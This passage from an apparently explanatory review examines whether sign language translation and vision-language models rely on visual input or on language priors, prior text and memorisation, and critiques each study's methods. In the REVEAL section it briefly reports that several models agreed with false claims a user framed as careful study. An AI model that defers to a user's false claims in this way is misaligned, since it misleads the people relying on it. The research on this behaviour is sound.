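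In Ranum and colleagues' tests on PHOENIX-2014T, shuffling the frames left 20% to 33% of the content, while masking the hands or the face alone left at least 62%. These figures suggest that the systems rely more on the order of the frames than on the hands or the face, although Ranum and colleagues write that they rely on it less. CSL-Daily was the only dataset on which masking the hands did more harm than shuffling. The strong effect of shuffling is some evidence that the systems follow the movement of the signs, but shuffled video is also very unlike their training data.

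### Which words survive

In both datasets, function words survived better than content words under every kind of damage, including pure noise. In the PHOENIX test sentences, the ten most frequent function words make up 76% of all function words, compared with 19% for the ten most frequent content words. A system that has learned those ten function words can therefore supply most of the function words in a German forecast.

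The German test sentences contain 1,155 prepositions, but the glosses for the same videos contain only 57. Hu and colleagues designed their gloss-free system around this difference. It produces only content words from the video. A separate model that never receives the video then adds function words, such as articles, and puts everything in German, Chinese or English word order.

Single words also survived better than four-word sequences, so the outputs from damaged video were not just stock phrases copied whole. Memorization still plays a part. Thirty-one PHOENIX test sentences also occur word for word in the training data, and their average BLEU-4 score was 52.5, compared with 21.4 for the others. The gap was smaller on the content questions, at 79.7% against 57.1%. A system that has memorized a forecast may need only a few visible signs to retrieve all of it, so this is another way a translation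 can survive heavy damage to the video.

### Better evidence for glosses

On undamaged video, the content questions separate the gloss-based system from the rest much more clearly than BLEU-4 does. The gloss-based system answered 65.5% of the PHOENIX questions correctly, while the gloss-free systems answered 53% to 56%. On CSL-Daily, it answered 61.6% correctly, and the best gloss-free system answered 41.2%. Its BLEU-4 score on PHOENIX-2014T was the second highest, a tenth of a point behind a gloss-free system.

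The gloss-based system conveyed more of the signed content than the others did. This supports part of what Hamidullah and colleagues claim, with more systems and a better measure. It doesn't show that the others ignored the video, since they may have used it but misinterpreted it. The comparison still includes only one gloss-based system, whose training differed from the others' in more than the glosses. Like the gloss-free systems, it kept at least 64% of its PHOENIX score with the hands hidden, so glosses didn't make it depend on the hands.

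### A new signer

The damage in these tests is artificial. In *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025) tested a change that happens in ordinary use, a different person signing. In the standard split of PHOENIX-2014T, the same nine signers appear in the training and test videos. Artiaga and colleagues instead trained three gloss-free systems repeatedly, each time holding out all videos of one signer for testing.

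| System | BLEU-4, familiar signers | BLEU-4, new signer (average of nine) |
|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 10.53 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 10.24 |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 4.18 |

For each system, the abstract reports the result for a single signer, which makes the fall look steeper. A shortage of training videos doesn't explain the losses, because SignCL scored only 4.79 for one signer even with a training set larger than the standard one.

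Ranum and colleagues also tested SignCL and GFSLT-VLP. SignCL kept 83% of its BLEU-4 score when they hid the hands of familiar signers, but only 18% with a new signer whose hands were in full view. GFSLT-VLP kept 80% and 49% in the same two tests. Both systems seem to have learned how particular people sign, and their good results with hidden hands may partly depend on that. A related problem can arise in CSL-Daily, where several signers perform the same sentences, so a test sentence may already be in the training data with someone else signing it.

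With new signers, SignCL often defaulted to stock phrases from weather programmes. It translated one signer's "good evening" to the viewers as a wish for a nice evening and a reminder to take care. It translated another sentence, about a mostly clear night, as a forecast of rain between Rhineland-Palatinate and Brandenburg. A person who knows German Sign Language could presumably understand the signing, but SignCL's encoder may have failed on an unfamiliar signer. Comparing these translations with SignCL's output without any video would show how much the new signers' videos still contributed.

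## What do the tests find in general image and video models?

General-purpose models use the picture. When researchers take the image away, accuracy on yes/no questions about objects falls from about 95% to about 50%, the level of guessing. But the models often keep their answer when only the evidence for it is removed, and many answer even when there is nothing to see. How often this happens depends on the question, the prompt and the model. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

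### Damage to the whole picture

Lan and colleagues tested open-weight models on 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. The right answer is "yes" for about half of the questions. Deleting 75% of the visual tokens, which may remove less than 75% of the information, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B scored slightly higher with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

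Damaging the pixels lowered accuracy more. The table gives the average accuracy of seven models on POPE and two other benchmarks: A-OKVQA, whose questions also require general knowledge, and MME, which covers a wide range of visual tasks.

| Image | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% blacked out | 87% | 75% | 78% |
| 75% blacked out | 78% | 68% | 73% |
| Noise, p = 0.5 | 89% | 74% | 79% |
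| Noise, p = 0.75 | 67% | 68% | 76% |
| No image | 51% | 46% | 53% |

Lan and colleagues argue that accuracy falls too little for such severe damage. But a quarter of a photograph is often enough to recognize a dog, so accuracy need not fall in proportion to the hidden area. Judging whether 78% is suspiciously high would require human scores on the same damaged pictures.

The table is better evidence that the effect of damage depends on the questions. On POPE, the clean image adds about 44 points compared with no image, and heavy noise removes 29 of them. On MME, the clean image adds 32 points, and the same noise removes only 9. The same damage can therefore make a model look fragile on one benchmark and robust on another.

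### Damage to the object in question

Lan and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the object itself by taking POPE questions with the right answer "yes" and hiding only the object in question. The seven models said "yes" 93% to 99% of the time on the original pictures, 67% to 94% when the object's exact pixels were blacked out, and 44% to 84% when a black rectangle covered the whole area. Part of the difference between the two kinds of masking could come from the outline, which can reveal an object just as it can reveal a handshape.

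A stricter test used the image generator Gemini 3 to replace the object with an unrelated one, which made "no" the right answer. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. In the example Lan and colleagues show, the model still reports a baseball glove that is no longer there.

These errors mostly come from the rest of the photograph, though they look like the effect of language priors. The model relies on visual evidence about the scene rather than the object, such as a baseball field that makes a glove likely. Without any image, the models showed little preference for "yes" or "no", so the wording of the question doesn't explain the answers.

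The models also reacted to the edits more than their answers suggest. Lan and colleagues measured the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and this difference shrank after every kind of edit, often without changing the answer. When they instead asked which objects were in the picture, replacing an object cut its average probability as an answer by 79%. A yes/no question names the object, which may help explain why models still wrongly answer "yes".

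Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, reports that blurring the relevant part of the image left the model's output nearly unchanged on 40% to 97% of questions. Zhang located that part with an object detector, computed the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities for the clean and blurred images, and counted the output as nearly unchanged if the divergence was below 0.05. Noticeable changes can still fall below this threshold. If a model's probability of "yes" drops from 90% to 80% and "no" rises from 10% to 20%, the divergence is only 0.04, so Zhang counts the model as insensitive.

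The 97% is the highest of 18 results, from six models on three benchmarks. The share was typically highest on HallusionBench, which contains many charts and diagrams. The detector often failed to find the relevant part of these. In a check with 200 questions, 42% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers fell below the threshold when Zhang blurred the relevant region, but only 6% did when the whole image was blurred, so the model wasn't ignoring images in general. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, the share for blurred regions was 25%, so the size of the gap depends on the threshold.

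Questions about absent objects also pose a problem. If the picture contains no spoon, there is no region to blur, and Zhang's procedure should blur the whole image instead. It did so for fewer than 3% of the POPE questions, although about half of the POPE questions in Lan and colleagues' sample concern absent objects. The detector therefore probably marked something else in many pictures. If a model correctly answers that there is no spoon, blurring a fork should not change its answer. This might also help explain why different models tended to be insensitive on the same questions.

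Zhang argues that the encoder registers the damage but the language model doesn't act on it. On 83 images for which Qwen3-VL-8B had shown low sensitivity, a simple classifier using the encoder's output could tell blurred from clean images 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's most probable word changed on only 2% to 11% of the same images. However, the classifier only has to detect blur, and detecting blur needn't change the answer. A person can see that a spoon is blurred and still correctly say it's a spoon.

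Most unchanged answers were right. Qwen3-VL-8B made errors on 10.5% of POPE questions in the fifth where its output changed least, and on none in the fifth where it changed most. On MMVP, a benchmark of basic visual distinctions, it by contrast made fewer errors in the fifth where its output changed least (15%) than in the fifth where it changed most (25%).

### Videos without the answer

Testers don't have to judge how much evidence is left in a blank or unrelated video, because the right response is to say that the video doesn't contain the answer. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* used cooking videos and asked which action came first or last, or in what order the actions happened. It replaced each video with a black one, an unrelated one, or a version with its segments reordered. For black and unrelated videos, one of the four options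 was that the answer could not be determined. For reordered videos, the right answer followed the new order.

| | Blank (10 seconds) | Unrelated | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 96.1% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3% | 72.4% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.9% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 18.1% | 20.5% | 17.2% |

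In every condition, the open-weight models scored below the 25% expected from random choice, so they were biased toward wrong answers. Across all six models, 56% to 70% of errors matched the order in the original recipe, compared with 2.6% of people's errors and the roughly 33% expected if errors were spread evenly. This is good evidence that expectations about cooking shaped the models' answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did no better than the 7-billion-parameter version.

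Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano had opposite strengths. Gemini usually recognized that an unrelated video didn't contain the answer, but rarely did so for a black one. A model that ignored the video would fail both tests equally, so black frames seem to cause Gemini a separate problem. Gemini's score fell further, to 1.0%, when the black video lasted 45 seconds, while GPT-5-nano's stayed at about 56%. Gemini receives more frames as the video gets longer, but GPT-5-nano always receives the same number. One speculative explanation in the paper is that the many empty visual tokens make Gemini rely more on the prompt. GPT-5-nano's better result on black videos doesn't show that it is better grounded overall, because it did no better than chance on reordered ones.

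How the visual evidence was lost also mattered in still images. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" to the yes/no options for POPE. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of the very noisy pictures and Gemma-3-12B for 78%, but both chose it for fewer than 10% of pictures that were three-quarters black, and never when there was no image. The other five models rarely chose "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B also had the lowest accuracy on very noisy pictures when they could answer only "yes" or "no", so some of their errors there may have been forced guesses.

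Whether a model refuses to answer can also depend on the type of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) counted how often models explicitly refused when they received no images. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

A model can also score well without images for reasons that have little to do with knowledge of the world. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models without images answered "3" to every question in one task and "0" to every question in another. They scored 43% and 51%, because those numbers were often right. In a multiple-choice task about volume, the models averaged 81% without images, apparently because the position of an option gave away the answer. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 55% because it disrupted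 that shortcut, not because it weakened the models' vision.

### When the prompt suggests an answer

The same video can have a large or small effect on a model's reply, depending on the prompt. REVEAL tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a real video, a black one and one of random noise. It paired each with a neutral prompt ("What is happening in this video?") and with an assertive prompt that contained the suggested answer, then compared the probabilities of the reply's first word.

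| KL divergence between | Neutral prompt | Assertive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real and black video | 4.27 | 0.48 |
| Real and noise video | 1.98 | 0.10 |

With the assertive prompt, the first word was almost as predictable from random noise as from the real video. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* concludes that the video no longer had any causal effect, which is too strong a conclusion from a test of one model and one word. The neutral question is also open-ended, while the published example of the assertive prompt is multiple-choice. Multiple-choice answers usually begin with one of a few letters, so this difference in format could reduce the divergence by itself. A fairer comparison would give the same options in both prompts and change only the suggestion.

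Prompts of intermediate strength gave divergences of 2.06 and 2.24 between real and black video, and the stronger prompt gave the higher figure. So the effect of the video doesn't fall steadily as the prompts get stronger, although the paper describes a steady fall.

The pressure in this experiment comes from the prompt, not from a forced wrong opening, so the model only has to contradict the user.

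In another REVEAL test, the prompt made a false claim about the video, presented it as the result of careful study, and asked whether the model agreed. People rejected 90% of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 79%, but GPT-5-nano rejected 48% and the open-weight models between 26% and 41%. The paper acknowledges that, because the test included no true claims, it can't distinguish deference to the user from a general habit of agreeing.

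### When image and text disagree

Text can also be a legitimate source of information. Ghosh and colleagues showed models an image of one arithmetic problem together with the text of another, so the answer revealed which problem the model had solved. In a second test, they paired 229 charts with written reports that supported a different answer to the same question. They then damaged either the image or the text.

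Ghosh and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference as the average log-probability per token of the text's answer minus that of the image's answer. In the arithmetic test, five of the six models' preferences shifted more when the text was damaged than when the image was. In the chart test, all six shifted more when the chart was damaged. The pattern held after they adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy, and when they replaced the charts with pictures of tables.

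They conclude that reliance on images and text depends on the task. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that a model can only stop following a source it was already following. Their results for GPT-5.6-Luna, which they tested on its written answers alone, fit this well. With clean arithmetic problems, it followed the text 60% to 66% of the time, so it could move at most 34 to 40 percentage points towards the text and 60 to 66 points towards the image. It moved 32 points towards the text when the image was damaged, and 61 points towards the image when the text was damaged. It therefore switched almost completely to the clean source in both cases, and the difference comes mainly from how often it followed each source when both were clean.

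In the chart test, GPT-5.6-Luna started from a different point, because it already relied mostly on the chart. Even when the chart was lightly damaged, it followed the report in only 3.5% of usable answers. Damaging the report could therefore hardly increase its reliance on the chart, but moderate or heavy damage to the chart made it switch to the report. Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved similarly.

Both models followed the image when it was clear and stopped relying on it when it became hard to read, which is close to what the ideal reader in the rain and snow example would do. The results therefore don't show that the models' language priors dominate. The test wasn't designed to show this, because the competing answer came from a document and not from those priors.

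The asymmetry in Qwen2.5-VL-7B still depended on wording, falling from 0.81 to 0.06 when Ghosh and colleagues described the two arithmetic problems in neutral terms. Four other models kept a clear asymmetry with either wording.

### Invented and omitted events

Expectations can also come from the rest of a video. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) made nine versions of each of 1,000 videos, 9,000 in total, by inserting a clip from another video at the start, middle or end. The clip had high, medium or low similarity to the original video. Models described these videos, and a language model compared the descriptions with lists of the actual events.

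| Model | Described events that were invented | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.7% | 39.3% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.3% | 37.3% | 35.1% |
| Video-LLaVA | 52.4% | 78.2% | 85.9% |

Lee and colleagues attribute such errors largely to a "narrative prior", a tendency to prefer a coherent story to what the video shows. The table can't establish this, because a model may invent and omit events in any video. Lee and colleagues therefore also gave three older models eight frames of the original video, with and without one extra frame from the foreign clip. The extra frame raised the share of invented events from 48.3% to 52.3% in Video-LLaVA, from 46.3% to 47.9% in LLaVA-NeXT-Video, and from 24.9% to 26.6% in LLaVA-OneVision. Each model's rate without the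 foreign frame was thus more than nine-tenths of its rate with it. Two of the three models also omitted fewer original events with the extra frame.

All three models omitted the inserted event more often when it was part of the longer video than when they saw the clip alone. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's omission rate, for example, rose from 68% to 83%. But the models received eight frames of the clip when it was alone and only one within the longer video. Having fewer frames would explain the extra omissions without any preference for a coherent story.

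An omission doesn't prove that the model missed the event, either. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B distinguished inserted events from events that weren't in the video 97% of the time, yet it left about a third of the inserted events out of its descriptions. As in the POPE tests, asking about a named object or event measures something different from asking for an open description.

Giving models more frames generally reduced errors, though not in every model. The table shows the results for the two models that Lee and colleagues tested with up to 64 frames.

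| Frames | LLaVA-NeXT-Video: invented | LLaVA-NeXT-Video: inserted events omitted | mPLUG-Owl3: invented | mPLUG-Owl3: inserted events omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43.1% | 75.5% | 36.7% | 57.2% |
| 16 | 38.2% | 73.0% | 33.7% | 51.9% |
| 32 | 34.4% | 73.5% | 32.5% | 47.0% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 75.7% | 21.5% | 33.6% |

Lee and colleagues interpret this as models relying more on the narrative prior when they receive fewer frames. The invented events fit that reading, since a model with less evidence has more gaps to fill. The omissions more obviously occur because a model can't describe what happens between the frames it receives. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's omissions of inserted events barely changed, so extra frames don't help every model report what they contain.

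REVEAL includes the reverse manipulation, which removes an important action from a video and presents the rest as complete. When asked to describe only what was visible, Gemini 2.5 Pro added nothing in 38% of 100 videos, compared with 78% for people. The gap was much narrower when they had to choose the right sequence of actions from four options, where Gemini scored 70% and people scored 82%. The language model that judged the descriptions followed very strict rules and failed any description that inferred a cause or an intention, so the 62% that failed did not all describe the missing action.

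### Do the findings hold for newer models?

Most of these experiments have not been repeated with the leading models of late 2026.

| Test | Most recent models included |
|---|---|
| Damaged and edited pictures (Lan and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL, up to 32 billion parameters |
| Blurred regions (Zhang) | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Blank, unrelated and reordered videos (REVEAL) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano |
| Assertive prompts with noise videos (REVEAL) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
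| Inserted clips (Lee and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o |
| Conflicting image and text (Ghosh and colleagues) | GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash |

The newest models in the table switched most clearly to the readable source, but their test differed from the one used on the others, so this isn't evidence that models have improved.

A few other experiments from 2026 tested newer models without the images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 4,751 questions this way, and at least one of the five was right on 46% of them. That figure alone doesn't show how strong the models' priors are. Five models guessing at random between four options would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time, but some of the questions were open-ended and much harder to guess.

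*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models on driving decisions and replaced the view of the road with other inputs. Kimi K3 made the same decision for a blank image as for the real one only 23% of the time, but it also made the same decision only 21% of the time when it received the identical image twice. The difference between its blank-image and real-image decisions is therefore weak evidence that it used the view of the road. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, made the same decision 59% of the time for identical images and less than 1% of the time when the image was replaced with a blank one, which is much better evidence that the image mattered.

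The same experiment shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of counterfactual input. The small model SmolVLM kept its decision 90% of the time when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but only 10% of the time when there was no image. The first result alone would suggest that the model ignores what it sees, and the second that it relies heavily on vision.

Newer models show mixed results on tests that leave the picture intact. In *CueClash* (2026), which asks about spatial relations in pictures, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave answers that followed the image and were right 76% to 86% of the time. In many of their errors, the models used the image but misread it, judging depth by the flat layout of the picture.

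*Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (2026) tested models on comparing objects that are hard to describe in words. GPT-6 Astra averaged 68.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 26.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 15.5%. These scores measure visual skill rather than language priors, but they differ so much that a result for one of these models is a poor guide to how another would respond to a damaged picture.

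## Can a model recover once false text stands in its answer?

After a forced wrong opening, a model may return to the video later in a long answer, or it may add errors that fit the first one. An early test, from 2024, removed the image to examine how the earlier text influenced the answer.

### The text-inertia test

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, had the models LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra describe photographs in detail. They used CHAIR to find objects that weren't in the photographs and then, in a sample of 500, tested whether the text alone would bring these objects back:

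1. Cut the description off just before the invented object.
2. Remove the photograph, but keep the prompt and the remaining text.
3. Let the model continue, and take the first ten tokens.
4. Ask GPT-4 whether they mention the same object, counting synonyms.

Suppose a model describing a photograph has written "A man sits at a table. Next to his plate is a" and then adds "fork", though the photograph shows no fork. The test removes the photograph and checks whether the model still continues the same text with "fork". Hallucinations that recurred without the image made up a substantial share of the total in all three models. Liu and colleagues called this "text inertia", a term that now also covers a model's tendency to continue from earlier text even when the visual input contradicts it.

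The words before the cut were enough for the model to name the invented object again. But the model wrote those words while it had the photograph, so they contain some visual information, and a fork that was really in the photograph might return just as often. Liu and colleagues didn't report how often correctly mentioned objects came back. The remaining text may also contain no errors, so the test is more about how a first error arises than about recovery from one.

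### Errors that build on errors

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes text-only models that made further false claims in line with an earlier one, although they could recognize those claims as false. It names exposure bias as the likely cause, a lack of practice with wrong text that also affects translation models. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) studies the same problem in models with vision. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tests whole conversations, in which the error may come from the user or the model's own earlier replies.

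In an ordinary caption, it is hard to tell whether one error caused another. *Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) used GPT-4o to check 500 captions and counted a later hallucination as snowballed if it depended logically on the first. For example, a nonexistent leash would count if the caption had already mentioned a nonexistent dog. But the same blurry shape in the photograph could have led the model to report both, without the first error causing the second.

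*Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025) damaged different parts of videos and found that damage to the first 10% of frames increased hallucination most. It concluded that early errors spread, but the opening frames may contain more information about the scene, and the experiment didn't change the text. Inserting a known error into the text avoids both problems.

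### The LogicGraph protocol

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, did this with 100 questions about videos that averaged about 8 seconds. The questions ask what a person could do or will probably do next. The researchers removed the answer options so that the models couldn't answer by elimination, and kept only questions with reasoning that led to the right answer.

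GPT-4o divided the reasoning into steps and listed the entities, attributes and relations in each, such as a cup, its colour and its position on a table. It then proposed plausible but false replacements for one of them. Zhu and colleagues inserted the replacement with the highest score under the model they were testing:

score = ½ × (average log-probability of the replacement's tokens + average log-probability of the whole sentence's tokens)

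The model received the video and the reasoning up to the end of the altered step, which was the first, second or third, and continued from there. The five models were Keye-Preview, Keye-1.5, LongVILA-R1, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each wrote three continuations per question, and another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, sorted them into four classes:

- **Contamination:** the model accepts the false detail, justifies it, wavers over it or mentions it in the final description.
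- **Passive reflection:** the model follows the video and never mentions the false detail.
- **Explicit reflection:** the model rejects the false detail and cites the video.
- **Collapse:** the text becomes repetitive or incoherent.

The table gives averages over the five models. Collapse is left out because it never exceeded 1%.

| False detail | Step | Correct final answer | Contamination | Passive reflection | Explicit reflection |
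|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | First | 39% | 84% | 15% | 2% |
| Entity | Second | 39% | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Entity | Third | 56% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Attribute | First | 58% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Attribute | Second | 65% | 64% | 35% | 1% |
| Attribute | Third | 67% | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| Relation | First | 48% | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Relation | Second | 56% | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Relation | Third | 71% | 67% | 30% | 3% |

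### What "less than 10%" counts

Zhu and colleagues' main result is that models correct themselves in less than 10% of cases, but this counts only explicit reflection, which peaked at 7% for LongVILA-R1 with a false entity in the third step. Passive reflection ranged from 7% to 49%, and between 28% and 81% of final answers were correct.

Passive reflection does no harm if the user needs only the conclusion, but someone who reads the whole text finds a false statement followed by others that conflict with it. Passive reflection also does not prove that the model went back to the video, because the question and the unaltered steps may have been enough to reach the right answer. Zhu and colleagues could have checked this by running the same continuations without the video.

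The contamination figures include some answers that many people would accept. Under the judge's instructions, an answer counts as contaminated if it expresses doubt about whether an object is a cup or a bottle, even though this doubt could be the start of a correction. A correct answer that mentions the false detail in passing also counts as contaminated.

Zhu and colleagues' figures contradict their claim that most correct answers came from passive reflection. On average, 56% of final answers were correct, but passive reflection occurred in 25% of cases and explicit reflection in 1%. At least 29% of cases must therefore combine a correct answer with contamination. The scoring may explain part of the mismatch. Zhu and colleagues describe their setting as "pass@3", which normally counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is right, but they also mention a majority vote.

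It gives no accuracy for the same questions with unaltered reasoning, so the cost of the false detail can't be calculated.

### Late errors and repeated errors

Accuracy was higher when the error came later. With false relations, it rose from 48% when the error was in the first step to 71% when it was in the third. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the true text that comes before a later error, rather than to better use of the video.

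Contamination for entities was 84% whether the error came in the first or the third step. With the later error, it rose slightly for attributes and fell clearly only for relations. So the models reached the right answer more often after a late error, but for entities and attributes they did not abandon the false detail more often. The two true steps before a late error may already have settled the answer, or the detail in the third step may matter less to it. Putting the same false sentence after different amounts of true text would distinguish between these explanations.

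Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by removing one occurrence of the false word from cases where it appeared twice. Contamination fell in nine of 20 comparisons and rose in two, while explicit reflection hardly changed. This is weak evidence that repetition strengthens an error, because the percentages imply groups of only 11 to 27 questions. The largest fall, 22 percentage points, was a difference of six questions.

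### Turning back with "but"

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) made five models begin their reasoning with a false statement. All five had been trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about images. For example, when the question was whether a lamp is above a table and the right answer was "yes", the reasoning began by stating that the image displays a lamp that is not above the table. Accuracy fell substantially on five sets of questions about spatial relations and counting. In two of the models, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, the probability of the correct option dropped to nearly zero.

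Adding "but I think" after the false statement restored much of the accuracy. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models still "know" the right answer. However, "but" also signals a contrast, and adding it lowered accuracy when the reasoning began with a true statement. In a yes/no question, a model can reach the right answer by contradicting the false statement, without using the image. Questions with four options are a better test, since "but" rules out only one option.

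Many of the correct answers contradicted the reasoning written just before them, and the models that best withstood the false start showed this inconsistency most. A model can therefore reach the correct answer while the text before it stays wrong, which may also explain the correct but contaminated answers in the LogicGraph test. Offering "I'm not sure" as an option didn't help. After a false start, the models chose it only 1% to 8% of the time.

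The closed models o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. But this was a different test, because Zhao and colleagues couldn't insert text into these models' reasoning and instead told them in the prompt to start from the false statement.

### Does the image lose influence as the answer grows?

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Drives the Probability Game of VLMs?*, tried to trace how much the image, the question and the answer's earlier words contribute at each point. They call these contributions causal drives. If P₀ is the probability of the answer so far without an image or a question, the definitions are:

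- visual drive = log₂[P(answer so far | image, no question) ÷ P₀]
- question drive = log₂[P(answer so far | question), averaged over images, ÷ P₀]
- prefix drive = log₂[P(newest token | earlier tokens), averaged over images and questions, ÷ P₀]

Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about images and videos, and InternVL2-8B answered questions about images. As answers grew, the influence of the text already written (the prefix drive) rose quickly and stayed high, while the influence of the visual input (the visual drive) and of the question usually declined. When the researchers sorted the answers into three groups, 74% followed this pattern. In 20%, the image and the question remained influential, and in 6% the visual drive was negative throughout.

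The formula itself causes part of the rise in the prefix drive, because it divides the probability of one token by the probability of the whole answer so far. Suppose every token has a probability of ½, regardless of the image, the question or the earlier words. After ten tokens, P₀ is 1/1,024 and the prefix drive is log₂(½ × 1,024) = 9, even though the earlier words have no influence. The other two drives are correctly zero.

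The decline in the visual drive is also hard to interpret. The score covers the whole answer so far, so it would stay level if the image stopped affecting the later words. It falls only if the image, without the question, makes those words less likely. That can easily happen, because a model given a picture of a bird and no question is unlikely to write "3".

Xiao and colleagues also removed one source at a time and measured the probability of the original tokens. It averaged 72% with all sources present, 65% without the image, 44% without the question and 3% without the earlier words. The model depends heavily on its earlier text, but a well-grounded model would too, since the second half of a sentence rarely makes sense without the first.

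They also tested whether the drives could detect answers based on the language prior in VLMBias, the benchmark with the three-legged birds. Subtracting the visual drive from the prefix drive separated these answers from visually grounded ones with an AUC of 0.767. The visual drive alone reached 0.747, and with only 170 answers the difference is well within the margin of error. The answers are also short, so the result is weak evidence about long ones. A more direct test would measure the log-probability margin at each position in a long answer, with the question left in place.

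Attention measurements also suggest a late loss of the image's influence. *Conscious Gaze* (Bu, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) examined 2,000 captions by InstructBLIP and found that 67% of hallucinations came after attention to the image had fallen below 20%. Once attention had shifted to the text, the probability of regaining visual grounding dropped by 84%. The 67% would mean little if a similar share of all objects mentioned in the captions came after that point.

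Their CHAIR scores are easier to interpret. When they raised the length limit from 64 to 512 tokens, the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 15% to 29% for InstructBLIP and from 9% to 16% for LLaVA-1.5, so objects added late in a caption are invented more often. One possible reason is that the models rely more on the text as it grows. Another is that models tend to name obvious objects first and small or doubtful ones later.

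### Reflection without a second look

Models that reason step by step sometimes signal that they are reconsidering something by writing "wait" or "let me check". *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that such remarks about the image became rarer as the reasoning went on, while those about the logic were most common midway through.

A model may write that it is checking its answer without looking at the image again. Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, found that hallucinations cluster after words such as "however". Models reflected without being prompted in 4 of 63 cases. When prompted, they corrected themselves in 8 of 72. In the paper's example, attention to the image didn't recover even when the model wrote "Let me check".

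Swapping the image gives more direct evidence, because a model that looks again should detect the change. According to *Keep the Image in Mind* (2026), earlier experiments of this kind found that reflective statements within an answer don't reliably make the model re-examine the image, but an explicit instruction in a new turn can. This may be because the new turn ends the flawed answer, so the model no longer has to continue it coherently.

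The image can still have an effect after the text has gone wrong. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, examined multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly after reasoning step by step. Before the reasoning began, the correct option was slightly ahead of the wrong one, 28.5% to 26.8%. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led 28.5% to 26.6%, and it stayed ahead.

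Pan and colleagues then replaced the image with blank, blurred or unrelated ones while keeping the text fixed. The real image added 3.6 percentage points to the correct option at the start of the reasoning and 7.4 at the end, while its contribution to the wrong option fell from 2.6 points to 1.5. In these cases, the image still influenced the model and favoured the correct option more strongly than at the start, but not strongly enough to outweigh the text.

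### Looking again or removing the false text

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Active Visual-Context Refinement, combines both approaches. When the model is uncertain, it can ask to check a specific time window, and it then receives those frames again. After a correction, it writes a short summary of the facts. The researchers tested this method on false entities in the first two steps. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

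| | Keye-Preview, first step | Keye-Preview, second step | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first step | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 36% | 35% | 28% | 35% |
| Instruction to focus on visual details | 37% | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| Check in words only | 38% | 39% | 27% | 36% |
| Full remedy | 47% | 44% | 36% | 41% |
| Full remedy without the new look | 37% | 36% | 28% | 34% |
| Full remedy without the summary | 44% | 40% | 32% | 41% |

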